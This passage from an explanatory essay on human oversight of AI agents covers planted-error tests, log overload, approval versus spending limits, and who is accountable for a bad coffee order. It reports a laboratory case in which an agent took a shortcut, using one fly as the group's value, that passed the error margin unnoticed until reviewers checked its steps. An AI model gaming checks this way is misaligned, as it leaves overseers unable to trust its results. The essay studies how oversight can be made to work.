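- The supervisor records her own judgment before she sees the agent's.
- Her employer plants known errors to test whether she catches them.
- The person who approves an action is not someone who benefits from it.
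- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it as a whole, so that she can judge related actions together.

Before seeing the agent's figure, the manager could write down how much coffee she would order. That would keep the figure from influencing her, but she would also arrive at 1,188 bags if she worked from the same faulty stock record.

Planted errors would provide the evidence that Green asks for, although an employer would need many of them. Even if the manager caught all 20 planted errors, her true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Planting errors might also keep her alert by making bad requests more frequent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse in performance reviews.

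They also respond to three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a person evaluates a search engine's results but has to authorize an agent's actions, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's usage records don't settle whether people adapt well.

Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that tired people may not read explanations, and that wrong explanations can mislead them.

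The last objection is that well-behaved agents will make supervision unnecessary. The reply is that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that people with conflicting needs will still use the same agents. It answers that objection well, but is weaker against the claim that supervision will matter less as agents fail less often.

The remedies experts propose come largely from research on other kinds of automation and AI, though some are new. No one yet knows whether they would improve the supervision of agents enough to justify the time they take.

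### What Passi and Singh saw in a laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) reach similar conclusions from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The two arguments are not independent, because Passi also co-wrote the other paper with Mitchell and Ghosh.

An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those results, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Similarly, a shop's agent could order the right amount of coffee by copying last week's order, and nobody would notice until sales changed.

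Passi and Singh conclude that a supervisor can step in effectively only if she knows what the agent can do, can observe what it is doing and can control what it may do. In the systems they observed, developers mostly provided ways to step in, such as pause buttons, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

A complete log doesn't solve this problem because it can take too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading these messages would take an average adult about half an hour. Passi and Singh recommend showing supervisors a few signals chosen for the task. The lead researcher, for example, checked a graph of how a fly's left and right legs moved, since they should alternate when it walks.

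Such signals can miss errors too. The laboratory uses two programming languages, one that numbers items from zero and another that numbers them from one. An agent that overlooked this would attach every label to the wrong video frame, but the legs on the graph would still alternate.

The fieldwork is good evidence of how a competent reviewer can miss mistakes, but a few cases can't show how often this happens. It provides less evidence about live supervision, because the laboratory examined the agents' finished work. The laboratory's researchers were also testing the agents, so they had more time and reason to look for shortcuts than most supervisors have.

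### From approving actions to setting limits

Some companies and practitioners argue that people should approve fewer actions and focus on setting limits, watching for problems and reviewing results. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 study of agent use that requiring approval of every action would slow agents down without necessarily making them safer. The case for fewer approvals is strongest where a limit, such as a spending cap, can stop harm automatically.

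Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows why setting limits and instructions in advance is also demanding. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much of the method to specify. The agent had to guess when instructions were sparse, and it did slightly worse in a small experiment. Detailed instructions made it more expensive to run, and the researchers worried that they had done the important thinking themselves. Similarly, if a manager had to foresee every mistake an agent could make in placing an order, delegating the order would save little or no work.

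Reviewing results may come too late to reverse the harm. It can also overload reviewers, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues against human oversight in general. He says that people advised by AI systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore the advice when it would help most. He recommends that decision makers who know they make this mistake commit in advance to following the AI. This makes sense where tests show that the AI decides better than the person. It is much riskier with an agent that may be acting on a false record or an attacker's instructions, because the commitment would remove the last chance to refuse.

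### Who is accountable for a bad order

If the manager approves the order for 1,188 bags and the chain has to sell the surplus at a loss, the approaches lead to different answers about who is responsible.

| Approach | Who would be accountable | What an investigator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, if it applied | The provider and the chain | Could the manager understand, override and stop the agent? |
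| A rule like the one for brokers | The company that passed the order on | Did it have an automatic limit on unusual orders? |
| Green | Whoever decided to rely on her approval | What evidence showed that such approvals catch mistakes? |
| Mitchell and colleagues, Passi and Singh | The developer and the chain, together with the manager | Did she have the information, time and authority to refuse? |
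| Limits and later review | Whoever set the limits and whoever reviewed the results | Was the loss within the limits, and how soon did anyone notice? |

In practice, a supervisor who approves an AI agent's action may be blamed if it goes wrong, because her name is on the approval. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. The AI Act offers some protection, since its fines apply to providers and deployers, but it doesn't stop an employer from dismissing the supervisor.

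Sharing responsibility is fairer to the manager but makes it easier for each company to blame the other, as PocketOS and Railway did. Passi and Singh therefore recommend that organizations decide before an agent starts work who can stop it, revoke its credentials and demand its records. They also recommend making access to those records a condition of buying the agent, so that an investigation doesn't depend on the seller's goodwill.
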